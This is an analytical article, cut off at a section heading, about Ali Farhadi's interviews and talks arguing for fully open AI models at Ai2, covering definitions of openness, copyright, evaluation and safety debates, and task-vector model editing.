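# Ali Farhadi's interviews and public talks on open AI and Ai2's mission

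## Farhadi, Ai2 and the record of his public appearances

Ali Farhadi is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works on computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images and video. From July 2023 to March 2026 he was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. While there, he argued in interviews, lectures and a statement to the US Senate that developers should publish their AI models together with the data and methods behind them. He now leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own large models.

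He became a professor in 2012 and joined Ai2 in 2015 to run its computer vision research, according to his speaker biography for an MIT Technology Review conference. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a startup whose neural networks could run on small, low-power devices instead of in a data center. Apple bought it for an estimated $200 million. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, counted the sale among Ai2's biggest commercial successes. GeekWire and the biography date the purchase to 2020, but Farhadi gave the year as 2019 in his Senate statement. He led machine learning work at Apple until Ai2's board chose him to succeed the founding chief executive, Oren Etzioni, after a search that took nearly a year and had a list of more than 50 names. He started on 31 July 2023.

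Farhadi studies what a machine has to know before it can act in the physical world. He likes to explain this with a video of a crow that watches someone fishing through a hole in the ice, flies down, pulls up the line with its beak and sets a foot on it so that it cannot slip back. He showed the video in his keynote at a Seattle technology conference in October 2023, transcribed in Madrona's *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi*, and again at Columbia University in February 2026, as Young (2026) reported for the university in *Approaching AI Like a Scientist*. Both times he argued that language models owe their success to a vast crawl of the web and a simple training goal, predicting the next word. A robot would need something like a crawl of the world, and nobody can yet send out enough robots to do that. So his team built THOR, a set of simulated houses in which software agents can open a fridge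 or pour a glass of water, and later found a way to generate such houses automatically. About ten years before the keynote, agents crossed these spaces without bumping into things roughly 10% of the time. By his account, the biggest improvement since then came from more training data, which is also what he most wants other developers to publish.

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, set up Ai2 in 2014 and died in 2018. Etzioni told GeekWire that Allen's estate was providing more than 95% of the institute's $100 million budget for 2022 and had committed to supporting it in perpetuity. Other donors have contributed since, but in March 2026 GeekWire still listed an Allen entity, the Fund for Science and Technology, as a major funder. Jody Allen, trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, sits on the board, according to Ai2's *About us* page. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, and Hope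 Cochran of the venture capital firm Madrona were also on the board in early 2025, according to GeekWire (2025).

The AI Economy's *Meet Ai2, the AI Research Lab* (2024) reported that Farhadi wanted the institute to do "fewer but bigger things" and that its work in late 2024 fell into three areas. The first was open models, chiefly the OLMo family of language models and Molmo, which handles images as well as text. The second was a research assistant for scientists, then unreleased and known as Nora, meant to read the literature and run code. The third was the environment, an interest of Allen's. EarthRanger, Ai2's software for tracking wildlife, was in use at 600 sites in 70 countries, Skylight helps authorities catch illegal fishing, and another team models the climate. Ai2 later expanded into medicine. In April 2025, its *Media center* page announced a $10 million investment in the Cancer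 AI Alliance, a consortium of cancer research centers and technology companies.

### What an outsider can inspect and change

Most of what Farhadi says about openness concerns how much of a model outsiders can access. In his Senate statement, he used the US Copyright Office's definition of an AI model as computer code and numerical values, called weights, that together perform a task such as predicting the next word. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on an enormous body of text (pre-training), then on smaller sets of examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and behaves as intended (post-training). Someone who trains the finished model a little further for their own purpose is fine-tuning it.

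Suppose a biologist asks a language model which gene causes a disease and gets a fluent but wrong answer. She wants to find out why and fix it.

A researcher studying a closed model, like OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, can try a hundred variants of a question and count the errors, but she cannot look at the weights or search the training data. OpenAI can also alter or withdraw the model while she is still studying it. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the tuned model stays on their servers.

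An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, gives her much more. She can download the weights, run the model on her own machines and keep that exact version for as long as she likes. She can measure what happens inside the network when it produces the wrong gene, and she can fine-tune it on correct papers. She can also do arithmetic on the weights. Farhadi gave an example in the 2023 keynote, using an image-recognition model. Fine-tuning had made the model better at the new task and worse at others. His team then took the original weights, θ₀, and the fine-tuned weights, θ₁, and computed points on the line between them:

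(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1.

Each point is a working model that needs no further training. One of these blends beat the fine-tuned model at the new task and the original at the control task. Customers of a closed model cannot try this because it requires the weights. Even with Llama's weights, the biologist cannot find out where the error came from. It may have come from a bad web page, a shortage of relevant papers, or post-training that rewarded confident answers, but Meta does not release the data she would need to tell which.

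If a fully open model produces a wrong sentence, a researcher can search for it in the training data. Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025 with its weights, its code and all of its training data, up to six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A month later it added OLMoTrace, a tool that matches phrases in the model's output to identical phrases in the training text. If the wrong sentence turns up on a web page, the researcher can read the page, count how many others repeat it, remove them and retrain the model. A match proves that the sentence was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, and Ai2 says only that the tool shows where a model "may have learned" a sequence of words. Retraining from the beginning would also cost far more than most laboratories can afford. Ai2 eases that problem a little by releasing checkpoints, copies of the model saved at stages of training,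 from which a user can restart. It has done so since the first OLMo in February 2024, including with Olmo 3 in November 2025.

Farhadi calls only this last kind of release open, and such releases have not been the strongest models. Ai2 described OLMo 2 32B as the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a group of academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. By March 2025, neither of those OpenAI models was a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

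### The appearances and their sources

The longest continuous texts date from Farhadi's first months in the job. Software transcribed the October 2023 keynote, leaving a gap marked inaudible in a passage about an experiment on infants and evidently turning "technique" into "tech thing". An AI system also drafted the summary at the top. GeekWire's *Fluid apps, open models and free markets* (2023) independently confirms the subject of the talk, so the transcript is a sound guide to his argument, though less reliable for his exact words. The wording of the Senate statement is more reliable because Ai2 prepared it in advance. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) dates the forum to 29 November 2023, and Ai2 (2023) reported that Farhadi traveled to Washington for it. The forum was a three-hour discussion, and the prepared text cannot show how he answered questions there.

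Most of the interviews were edited before publication. Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024) condenses an on-stage conversation into a few quotations. The Associated Press published questions and answers that it marked as edited for length and clarity; a reprint under the byline of O'Brien (2025), *AI nonprofit CEO says closed nature of most artificial intelligence research hinders*, is dated 25 February. The AI Economy, a newsletter by the journalist Ken Yeung, quotes Farhadi at greater length. Yeung met him at Ai2's office in October 2024, published the piece in November, and corrected details about Ai2's conservation software in December. Farhadi's call for a "glass box" comes from Steve Lohr's profile in The New York Times, and Ai2 (2023) then repeated the phrase in its own newsletter.

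The best source for Farhadi's unedited voice is GeekWire's 35-minute podcast episode *Open source will win* (2025). GeekWire drew two articles from it, which are easy to mistake for reports of separate interviews. *Open source will win*, the article that accompanied the episode, says Ai2 released an iPhone app "this week". In the follow-up, GeekWire dates the same release to "last week" and attributes the quotations to the podcast's "latest episode".

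Other appearances are less well documented. GeekWire's *Sen. Maria Cantwell says U.S. needs an AI Bill for education* (2024) covers a lunch where Farhadi shared the stage with the senator, but it focuses mostly on her. Technology Alliance's *IKYMI* (2024) puts attendance at more than 600. Newcomer's *Android Moment of Open Source AI* provides a video of a panel and the organizer's summary. The sources for the EmTech conference are MIT Technology Review's program entry *Building Confidence in AI Through Transparency* (2025) and a paragraph in an Ai2 newsletter (2025). GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* mostly paraphrases an interview he gave as a Microsoft executive after leaving Ai2.

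| Date | Occasion | Format | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | IA Summit, Seattle | Keynote | Machine-made transcript from Madrona |
| 19 October 2023 | The New York Times | Profile by Steve Lohr | Newspaper article |
| 29 November 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum, Washington | Statement and discussion | Full written statement by Farhadi |
| 3 May 2024 | Technology Alliance luncheon, Seattle | Conversation with Senator Maria Cantwell | Reporter's account in GeekWire |
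| 5 June 2024 | Axios AI+ Summit, New York | Interview on stage with Ina Fried | Reporter's account in Axios |
| 27 June 2024 | Cerebral Valley, New York | Panel | Video and summary from Newcomer |
| 2 October 2024 | IA Summit, Seattle | Panel on choosing between models | Event list of Ai2 |
| 30 October 2024 | TechCrunch Disrupt | Panel on "open" AI | Event list of Ai2 |
| 15 November 2024 (published) | The AI Economy newsletter | Interview | Article with long quotations in The AI Economy |
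| 15 February 2025 | GeekWire Podcast | Interview | Audio and two articles from GeekWire |
| February 2025 | Associated Press | Interview | Edited questions and answers from the Associated Press |
| March 2025 | Nvidia GTC | Conversation with Nvidia's Vartika Singh | Event list of Ai2 |
| April 2025 | Google Cloud Next | Conversation with Google's Karen Dahut | Event list of Ai2 |
| 6 May 2025 | EmTech AI, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Talk of half an hour | Program entry from MIT Technology Review |
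| 27 February 2026 | Columbia University, New York | Lecture | University's account by Young |
| August 2026 | GeekWire | Interview as a Microsoft executive | Reporter's account in GeekWire |

Many of the hosts had ties to Ai2. Madrona runs the IA Summit, and Cochran, one of its managing directors, was on Ai2's board by early 2025. Jon Turow, also of Madrona, moderated the Cerebral Valley panel. Google Cloud matched Ai2's $10 million for the cancer alliance, and Nvidia and the National Science Foundation back a five-year, $152 million program in which Ai2 builds open models for science. Hosts like these have little reason to press Farhadi on his weak points. The Cerebral Valley panel included Laurens van der Maaten of Meta, whose models Farhadi does not accept as open source, but Ai2 billed van der Maaten and the other guest, Jonathan Frankle of the software company Databricks, as fellow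 advocates of openness. The appearances are therefore good evidence of what Farhadi believes, but rather poor evidence of how his arguments hold up under questioning.

The table also lists no appearances between May 2025 and February 2026, a period in which Ai2 released Olmo 3. A later version of Ai2's *Media center* page shows no appearance by Farhadi after April 2025, and at Nvidia's conference in March 2026 his colleagues Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna spoke for the institute. But the same page omits both EmTech and the Columbia lecture, which Columbia Entrepreneurship's *Events Calendar* (2026) confirms for 27 February, so he may well have given other talks and interviews that it leaves out.

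The sources contain small errors. Ai2 says the Axios summit was in Washington, while Axios, which organized it, says it was in New York. Young calls Farhadi the founding chief executive of Ai2 in 2014, but that was Etzioni, and Farhadi joined in 2015.

Legal Tech Monitor's *No More Secrets* (2025) is too unreliable to use. It reads like a report of the EmTech talk, but all four full sentences it quotes had appeared earlier, two in Axios, one in the Senate statement and one in GeekWire. It also presents OLMo as one of the first language models to learn from large collections of web text. In the Senate statement, that description referred to ELMo, an Ai2 model from 2018 with a similar name. The first OLMo came out in February 2024.

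## What Farhadi counts as open AI, and why he asks for the training data

Farhadi has included the training data in his definition of an open model from the start. But between 2023 and 2025 he changed how he explained the definition, from listing what a developer must publish to listing what a user must be able to do.

The earliest version of Farhadi's argument for open training data comes from the end of his keynote, *The State of Open-Source Models & Importance of an Open AI Ecosystem* (Farhadi, 2023). He said that when a developer trains a model in private on unknown data and then tosses it "over the fence" with a license, the release is welcome but not nearly enough. He asked for the training data, the model's configuration and a system of evaluation connected to both. Eight days later, The New York Times published his call for a "glass box". Ai2 quoted him as saying that opening everything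 would let researchers explain "partly what's happening inside".

Farhadi gave his most exact definition of open AI in his Senate statement of November 2023. He described open and closed as a spectrum, on which a model is more open the more outsiders can inspect it, modify it and learn how the developer built it. He set the threshold for an open model at full release, "including the training data, model weights, training configurations, evaluations, and documentation". He called a model closed if its developer withholds information key to understanding how it was made or how it works. Taken literally, this definition makes even Llama closed, though he was less critical of open-weight models in later interviews.

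By October 2024, Farhadi was basing his case on how programmers share code. On a panel at that year's IA Summit, he said open-source software lets people learn from someone's work, build on it and fork it, which means copying it at some point and developing the copy in another direction. In February 2025 he told the Associated Press that he should be able to understand what a developer did, change it, fork it and use any part of it, and that once he publishes his own version, others should be able to do the same. That last expectation is closer to a duty than a freedom, and the Apache 2.0 license that Ai2 uses for OLMo does not impose it.

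### The argument from progress

At the end of the keynote, Farhadi argued that AI advanced because researchers published their work and others built on it. When a company hides its methods, anyone who wants to build a similar model has to rediscover them through hundreds of costly training experiments, so the field takes longer to solve the problems that remain.

His best evidence for the first premise is ELMo, Ai2's 2018 language model. Ai2 published the recipe, the weights, the code and an account of its weaknesses, and other researchers built better models by fixing those weaknesses. But the Senate statement does not list training data among the things Ai2 shared, so ELMo is better evidence for publishing methods than for publishing data.

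The second premise is plausible, but Farhadi may have overstated the environmental damage. In the keynote he compared the damage from a single experiment to that from hundreds of cars in a year. When Ai2 released the first OLMo four months later, it compared the emissions from a typical training run to those from nine American homes in a year, according to Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model*. A detailed paper on methods, including how the developer chose and mixed the data, would also prevent much of the duplication even if the data stayed private.

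Farhadi's conclusion that secrecy slows AI progress is the hardest part of his argument to check. In October 2024, when the leading companies were already secretive, he called the pace of AI "unprecedented" and said that open models were catching up fast. Progress might have been even faster without the secrecy, but he has not tried to measure the difference. He also leaves out that companies would have less reason to invest in their data if they had to publish it, even though he told the Associated Press that they invest heavily in it and regard it as intellectual property.

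### Why the weights are not enough

At the October 2024 panel, transcribed in Madrona's *Navigating the Model Landscape* (2024), Farhadi gave two technical reasons for wanting more than a model's weights. One is that users cannot fully undo a developer's pre-training choices. If the developer left out some kind of data, he said, a user who needs it is "pretty much doomed", whatever they do in post-training. With the training data and the checkpoints, the user could restart from an earlier stage.

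"Doomed" is too strong as a general rule. On the same panel, Saurabh Baji of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, described training a Cohere model further on Fujitsu's own Japanese data. The resulting model beat a much larger OpenAI model at what the customer needed, such as using the honorifics of formal business Japanese. Baji was promoting a product, and Cohere had already designed its models for many languages. Still, the example suggests that later training can greatly strengthen an ability that pre-training left weak.

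His other reason is the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's older abilities, which nothing in the process protects. A user who fine-tunes five times over, Farhadi warned in the keynote, might reach a point of no return with a model that cost millions of dollars. One remedy, which he credited to other researchers, is to mix some of the original data into the fine-tuning. The user then looks for weights θ that minimize

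L_new(θ) + λL_old(θ),

where L_new measures errors on the new examples, L_old measures errors on the original data, and λ sets how much the old abilities count. Someone who has only the weights cannot compute L_old, and has to make do with similar public text.

Farhadi's own research weakens this second argument. The blend of original and fine-tuned weights described in the keynote repaired the same kind of damage without any of the original data. His team also fine-tuned a model to be toxic, worked out how its weights had changed, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

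θ₀ − (θ_toxic − θ₀).

Farhadi said the new model was as accurate as the original and ten times less toxic, so users can repair more with weights alone than he suggested in 2024. But they cannot trace a fault to its source without the training data, which is a better reason to ask for it than the difficulty of repairing a model.

### Llama, Tülu and Ai2's own license

The panel's moderator, the journalist Eric Newcomer, asked Farhadi whether Llama was open source. He said no, "because there's very little we know about Llama". He praised the model and called open weights a step in the right direction, but he did not know what data had gone into it and could not fork it halfway through training. He also brought up "open washing", the practice of calling a product open to gain undeserved credit. When Newcomer asked whether he embraced the term, he said he was only quoting the media. He thought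 companies' desire for the "open" label showed how much it was worth.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also objects to Llama's license. In slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025), OSI urged people to correct anyone who calls Llama open source while Meta uses a license that OSI has not approved. Farhadi did not raise the license on the panel, and Ai2 had only recently fixed a similar problem of its own.

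In August 2023 Ai2 released Dolma, the three-trillion-token dataset it had built for OLMo, under its ImpACT license. Farhadi described the license to the Senate as a responsible AI license. It sorted releases by risk, and Dolma was medium-risk. The Decoder reported that researchers had to supply contact details to get Dolma. They could publish what they made from a medium-risk release but, Ai2 explained, could not pass on the release itself. Every version of the license also restricted how people could use the material. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) prohibited military weapons, military surveillance and publishing machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, among other uses.

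These terms are hard to reconcile with the freedoms Farhadi named in 2025. A researcher could not share the original Dolma at all, and could share an improved version only by binding its users to the same restrictions. Ai2 soon moved away from the license. It released the first OLMo in February 2024 under Apache 2.0, which allows any use, as VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift* reported. In April it moved Dolma to ODC-BY, which requires little more than attribution. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) gave the practical reason that researchers were using Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting what data closed models had trained on, and needed more freedom.

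Tülu 3 405B, released in January 2025, is a harder case because Ai2 did only the post-training, starting from the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Ai2 published the data and code for that stage. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI challenges DeepSeek on key benchmarks* quoted Ai2 as calling it "the largest fully open-source post-trained model to date". That is fair if "fully open-source" describes the post-training, but readers could easily take it to describe the whole model. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*, is an example of that reading.

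By Farhadi's standard, Tülu 3 405B is not open. The biologist could check whether its post-training rewarded confident answers, but she could not search Meta's pre-training text for the wrong gene. The European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* (2026) calls the base model "irrevocably closed" and notes that the finished model carries Meta's license. According to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs*, Ai2's Nathan Lambert also said the model was not fully open source, because Ai2 had no part in the pre-training. Yet the Associated Press introduced its interview with Farhadi by praising Tülu 3 405B and, in the next sentence, reporting Ai2's claim to build "truly open" systems.

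When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it described their architecture in detail but said of the training data only that it focused on science, coding and general knowledge, GeekWire reported. Responding for Ai2, Hajishirzi welcomed the release and asked for the data, the training methods, shared evaluations and intermediate checkpoints. Farhadi had not listed checkpoints in the Senate statement, though a user needs them to fork a model partway through training.

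### A definition that does not require all the data

The Open Source Initiative published its own definition of open-source AI, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, in 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to release the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must share whatever data they legally can and describe the rest in detail. A hospital could keep its patient records private, for example, if it described them well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set.

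The Open Source Initiative wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields like medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing the data. It also worried about differences between countries' laws. The Pile, a well-known open dataset, came down after a claim of copyright infringement in the United States but appeared to be legal to share in Japan. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the organization asked whether a model trained on such data would be open source only in Japan. Some methods also train a model across many sites without gathering the data in one place, so there is no dataset to publish.

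Farhadi and the Open Source Initiative also disagree on principle. He reasons by analogy with source code, and the Initiative rejects the analogy. Volunteers who helped draft its definition thought the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did. Critics on its forum sided with Farhadi. *The Missing Third Leg* argues that without the data, users have almost no freedom to study a model or to modify it beyond limited fine-tuning.

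Which definition is better depends on what the user wants to do. Under Farhadi's definition, the hospital could not call its model open if it withheld the training data to comply with privacy law, although he told the Senate that Ai2 releases its own models and datasets "when possible". The biologist might be unable to search the text her model learned from even if the model met the Open Source Initiative's definition. The two definitions often agree in practice. For example, OLMo passed the Initiative's test and Llama 2 failed. The Initiative called version 1.0 of its definition a "conversation starter" and planned to fix its major problems by the end of 2026.

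### Copyright and the cost of disclosure

When the Associated Press asked why so few developers share their data, Farhadi guessed that some of it contains "questionable material" and that companies see it as their real intellectual property, because it is expensive to prepare and strongly affects how a model behaves.

In the Senate statement he had also blamed the law. He said copyright law offers AI developers no safe harbor, which would protect those who meet set conditions, and no negligence standard, which would make them liable only for carelessness. A developer who publishes training data therefore invites complaints from anyone who finds their own work in it. The Open Source Initiative made the same point about Dolma. It suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on similar material, but proving it would be much harder and more expensive. Ai2 had written a small safe harbor into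 the ImpACT license. Users had to report what they planned to do with anything they built, and would lose the license if they sued someone else over such a report.

Farhadi also believes that training on copyrighted work is legal. In October 2023 he and seven colleagues signed Ai2's *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023), which asked the US Copyright Office or Congress to affirm that training is presumptively fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission, and courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Ai2 relied on two cases in which courts let Google and a group of libraries scan millions of books to make them searchable. It also argued that the nature of the work matters little because training has a different purpose from reading,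 that training requires whole works, and that it does not replace sales of the originals. Ai2 said courts should deal separately with model outputs that copy someone's work.

Ai2 admitted that "much or most" of its training data was under copyright. Dolma had more than five billion documents, too many to seek permission for each. Researchers had found only 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, less than a tenth of Dolma's size, and Ai2 said that training on that text alone would produce a weaker model. A year later, on the panel, Farhadi said that developers were now training models on a fraction of the data they once used, which weakens Ai2's objection to using only that text.

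A larger gap in the argument is that Ai2 reasoned that training communicates none of the original work to the public, but publishing the training data does exactly that. A court could accept everything Ai2 said about training and still find that releasing Dolma infringed copyright. Lambert conceded in *On the current definition of open-source AI*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that only some of Dolma was clear of such questions. Ai2 also suggested that courts should look favorably on developers who distribute data in a form that people cannot read, which would defeat the purpose of letting outsiders inspect it. It proposed that a responsible AI license should count in a developer's favor too, but it dropped Dolma's less than six months later.

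The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, replied that AI companies were relying on outdated cases. Copyright Alliance (2023) argued that, after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, a new purpose is not enough to establish fair use. Copyright Alliance (2025) later used the argument from progress to defend licensing, warning that if AI developers undermine it, people will create less original work and future models will have to learn from synthetic material.

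The Copyright Office did not give Ai2 the presumption it wanted. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Office's May 2025 report found that some training may be fair use and some may not, and treated market harm as an obstacle. The Office counted competition from new AI-generated works in the same genre as a possible harm, even if those works copied nothing. A law review article, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, calls that theory unconstitutional.

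The courts have not settled the matter either. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. The rulings in Bartz and Kadrey v. Meta, which was decided the same month, were limited to the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

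On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, stresses that the tool was meant to compete with Westlaw. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to apply more widely. However, the court insisted that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

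If purpose matters that much, Ai2 has a better case than most because it is a nonprofit that publishes its models for research. But that advantage may be shrinking, since Ai2 also promoted Olmo 3 for commercial use. And none of these three companies was in court for publishing its training data, which Farhadi wants every developer to do.

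## His case that openness makes AI more scientific and safer

Farhadi also thinks outsiders need the training data to judge how good a model is. At the October 2024 panel, Eric Newcomer asked which models were the smartest and the most cost-efficient. Farhadi declined to name any, because he considered evaluation "as non-scientific as it can get". According to Madrona's transcript, he complained that developers published tables every other week that compared "apples to oranges". Some of the figures came from benchmarks Ai2 had built, which he said others were misusing.

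Later that month he told The AI Economy that the field was in an "evaluation crisis". He said one model had scored so high on an Ai2 dataset that he thought the number was impossible, and that he later learned its developers had given it part of the answer, on purpose or by mistake. He named neither the model nor the dataset, so nobody can check his account. In June of that year, he had told Axios, "Without actual openness, it's hard to be scientific about the evaluation."

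He is not always consistent about benchmarks. In the same answer in which he dismissed them, he told the panel that the gap between open and closed models was "shrinking rapidly", which is hard to know without benchmarks. Five months later, Ai2 promoted OLMo 2 32B on its benchmark scores.

### Telling memory from ability

Suppose the biologist wants to know whether a model that scores 90% on a genetics benchmark understands genetics. Its training data may have included a web page with the questions and answers. She can't check this with a closed model, but if she has the training data, she can search it for each question and compare the model's score on the questions she finds with its score on the rest. A much higher score on the questions she finds suggests memorization, though widely copied questions may also be easier. To be sure, she would have to retrain the model without those questions.

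Ai2's OLMoTrace makes such searches fast. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, a paper Farhadi co-wrote, explain how. Reading all 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 32B for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 sorted the text in advance. It treated the text from each position onward as a separate entry and put the entries in order, so that software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Starting from each word of an answer, the software finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It then multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in that run:

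p(run) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

where p(t) is a token's share of the training data. Long runs of rare words get the lowest values. The software keeps the lowest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data:

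10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210.

The model may therefore have recalled this step instead of working it out. But the calculation is common, and finding a match does not show that the model had seen the whole problem. When Farhadi discussed the tool at Google's cloud conference in April 2025, Google's Karen Dahut said that people could now trace the data all the way back to its source, according to Ai2 (2025), but a matching phrase cannot prove that much.

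OLMoTrace also misses copies that someone has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and in passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

Reworded benchmark questions cause a similar problem. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) reports that researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make models appear to improve more than they have. This study is the best support for Farhadi's view of evaluation, because outsiders could not have done it on a closed model. But publishing training data does not keep benchmark questions out of it.

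Outsiders need the data more to explain an inflated score than to catch one. A tester can write new questions, keep them secret and put them to any model, open or closed. Farhadi told the panel that he expected people to choose between models this way, each using "my own benchmark". With a closed model, though, the questions go to the developer's servers the first time anyone asks them.

### The safety argument

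Farhadi spread his argument that openness makes AI safer across the Senate statement and three appearances in 2024. The argument starts with how quickly AI has been deployed. At Cerebral Valley, according to Newcomer, he said that people had never before deployed a technology on such a scale "with such a shallow understanding of what's going on". Three weeks earlier, he had told Axios that the industry had broken the public's trust by deploying AI "prematurely at scale".

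He also argues that safety is a technical problem before it is a policy problem. He says developers lack "parametric control" over a model's output, meaning they cannot reliably find out what a model has encoded, add or remove things, or correct it at scale. He told The AI Economy that telling people not to misuse a model will not make it any safer. Because he sees the problem as technical, he argues that it needs as many experts as possible. He told the Senate that "closed and safe are not synonyms". He later asked the Axios audience whether, if a technology that was already everywhere posed a "hypothetical threat", they would want only a handful of people to be able to fix it or "millions of experts".

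Farhadi is right about that. Withholding a model's weights and data does not make its answers accurate or unbiased, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are. But he usually draws a much stronger conclusion. In the interview with The AI Economy, he said that closing AI would be "the most dangerous thing" that could happen to AI and to humanity, and his premises do not support that claim.

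If developers barely understand their models, they should be careful about every kind of deployment, including publishing the weights. Some safety measures also work without much understanding of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that keeps the weights private can monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

The choice between a handful of experts and millions leaves out attackers, because when more people look for faults, more people can also exploit them. The maker of ordinary software can fix a fault by sending out a corrected version, which most users will install. If a model with public weights has a fault, its developer can publish a better model, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it.

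At Cerebral Valley, Jonathan Frankle of Databricks, an ally of Farhadi's, said he had sometimes held back features because of how people might use them. "There are risks in open-sourcing", he said, and "we have to balance that."

Farhadi is suspicious of talk about AI's dangers. He told The AI Economy that people first claimed only a few companies could build large language models. When others built them too, the claim became that only a few could be trusted with them. He blamed a "hype-making machine" run by for-profit companies. Companies with closed models do benefit from the second claim, but it could still be true.

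### Regulation

Farhadi says he is "not anti-policy" and that "there should be regulations". But he wants researchers to learn how to inspect and correct models first, and he thinks the wrong policy would be "way worse than not having a policy". In the Senate statement he called it premature to regulate explainability, which means working out why a model produces a particular output. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so developers could not obey a law that required it. He asked Congress instead to fund public computing power, data and evaluation, give developers reasonable legal protection, and promote education about AI.

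This is a good argument against one kind of rule, but it does not apply to rules that require things developers can already do, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting accidents. Farhadi also did not explain why a wrong policy would be so much worse than none. If he fears that a bad law would be hard to undo, he should worry more about releasing weights, because legislators can amend a law but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

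### Subtracting toxicity from a model

The 2023 keynote included an example of the technical control Farhadi wants: the experiment in which his team made a model toxic, then moved the original weights the opposite way. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which Farhadi co-wrote, give the details. They call the change in the weights, θ_toxic − θ₀, a "task vector", τ. The new model is

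θ_new = θ₀ − λτ,

where λ sets how far to move.

They used three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and made each one toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with high toxicity scores. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and chose the largest that kept perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, within half a point of the original model's. They then had each model write 1,000 passages after a provocative opening and used a classifier to count the toxic ones.

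| Model | Toxic passages before | Toxic passages after | Reduction | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.5 times | 25.2, 25.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 times | 18.5, 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.8% | 6 times | 16.4, 16.9 |

The best result is a sixfold reduction, not the "10x" in Madrona's transcript of the keynote, so Farhadi may have been exaggerating or thinking of another experiment. The method still beat the alternatives. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on non-toxic comments reduced toxic passages to only 1.8%. Training it to get worse at predicting toxic comments eliminated toxic passages, but also left it unable to predict ordinary text.

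Ilharco and colleagues warned that subtraction works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behavior strongly. It has also done worse on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that on Llama 2 7B, plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming other abilities, because the toxic vector overlapped with the vectors for harmless tasks. The researchers got better results by estimating the overlap from seven other fine-tuned models and removing it before subtracting. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes subtraction as an effective way to reduce toxicity, bias or restricted knowledge.

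But anyone who has the weights can also make the model more toxic by adding τ instead of subtracting it. With λ = 1, this produces the toxic model. In the case of GPT-2 Large, 57% of the toxic model's passages were toxic.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

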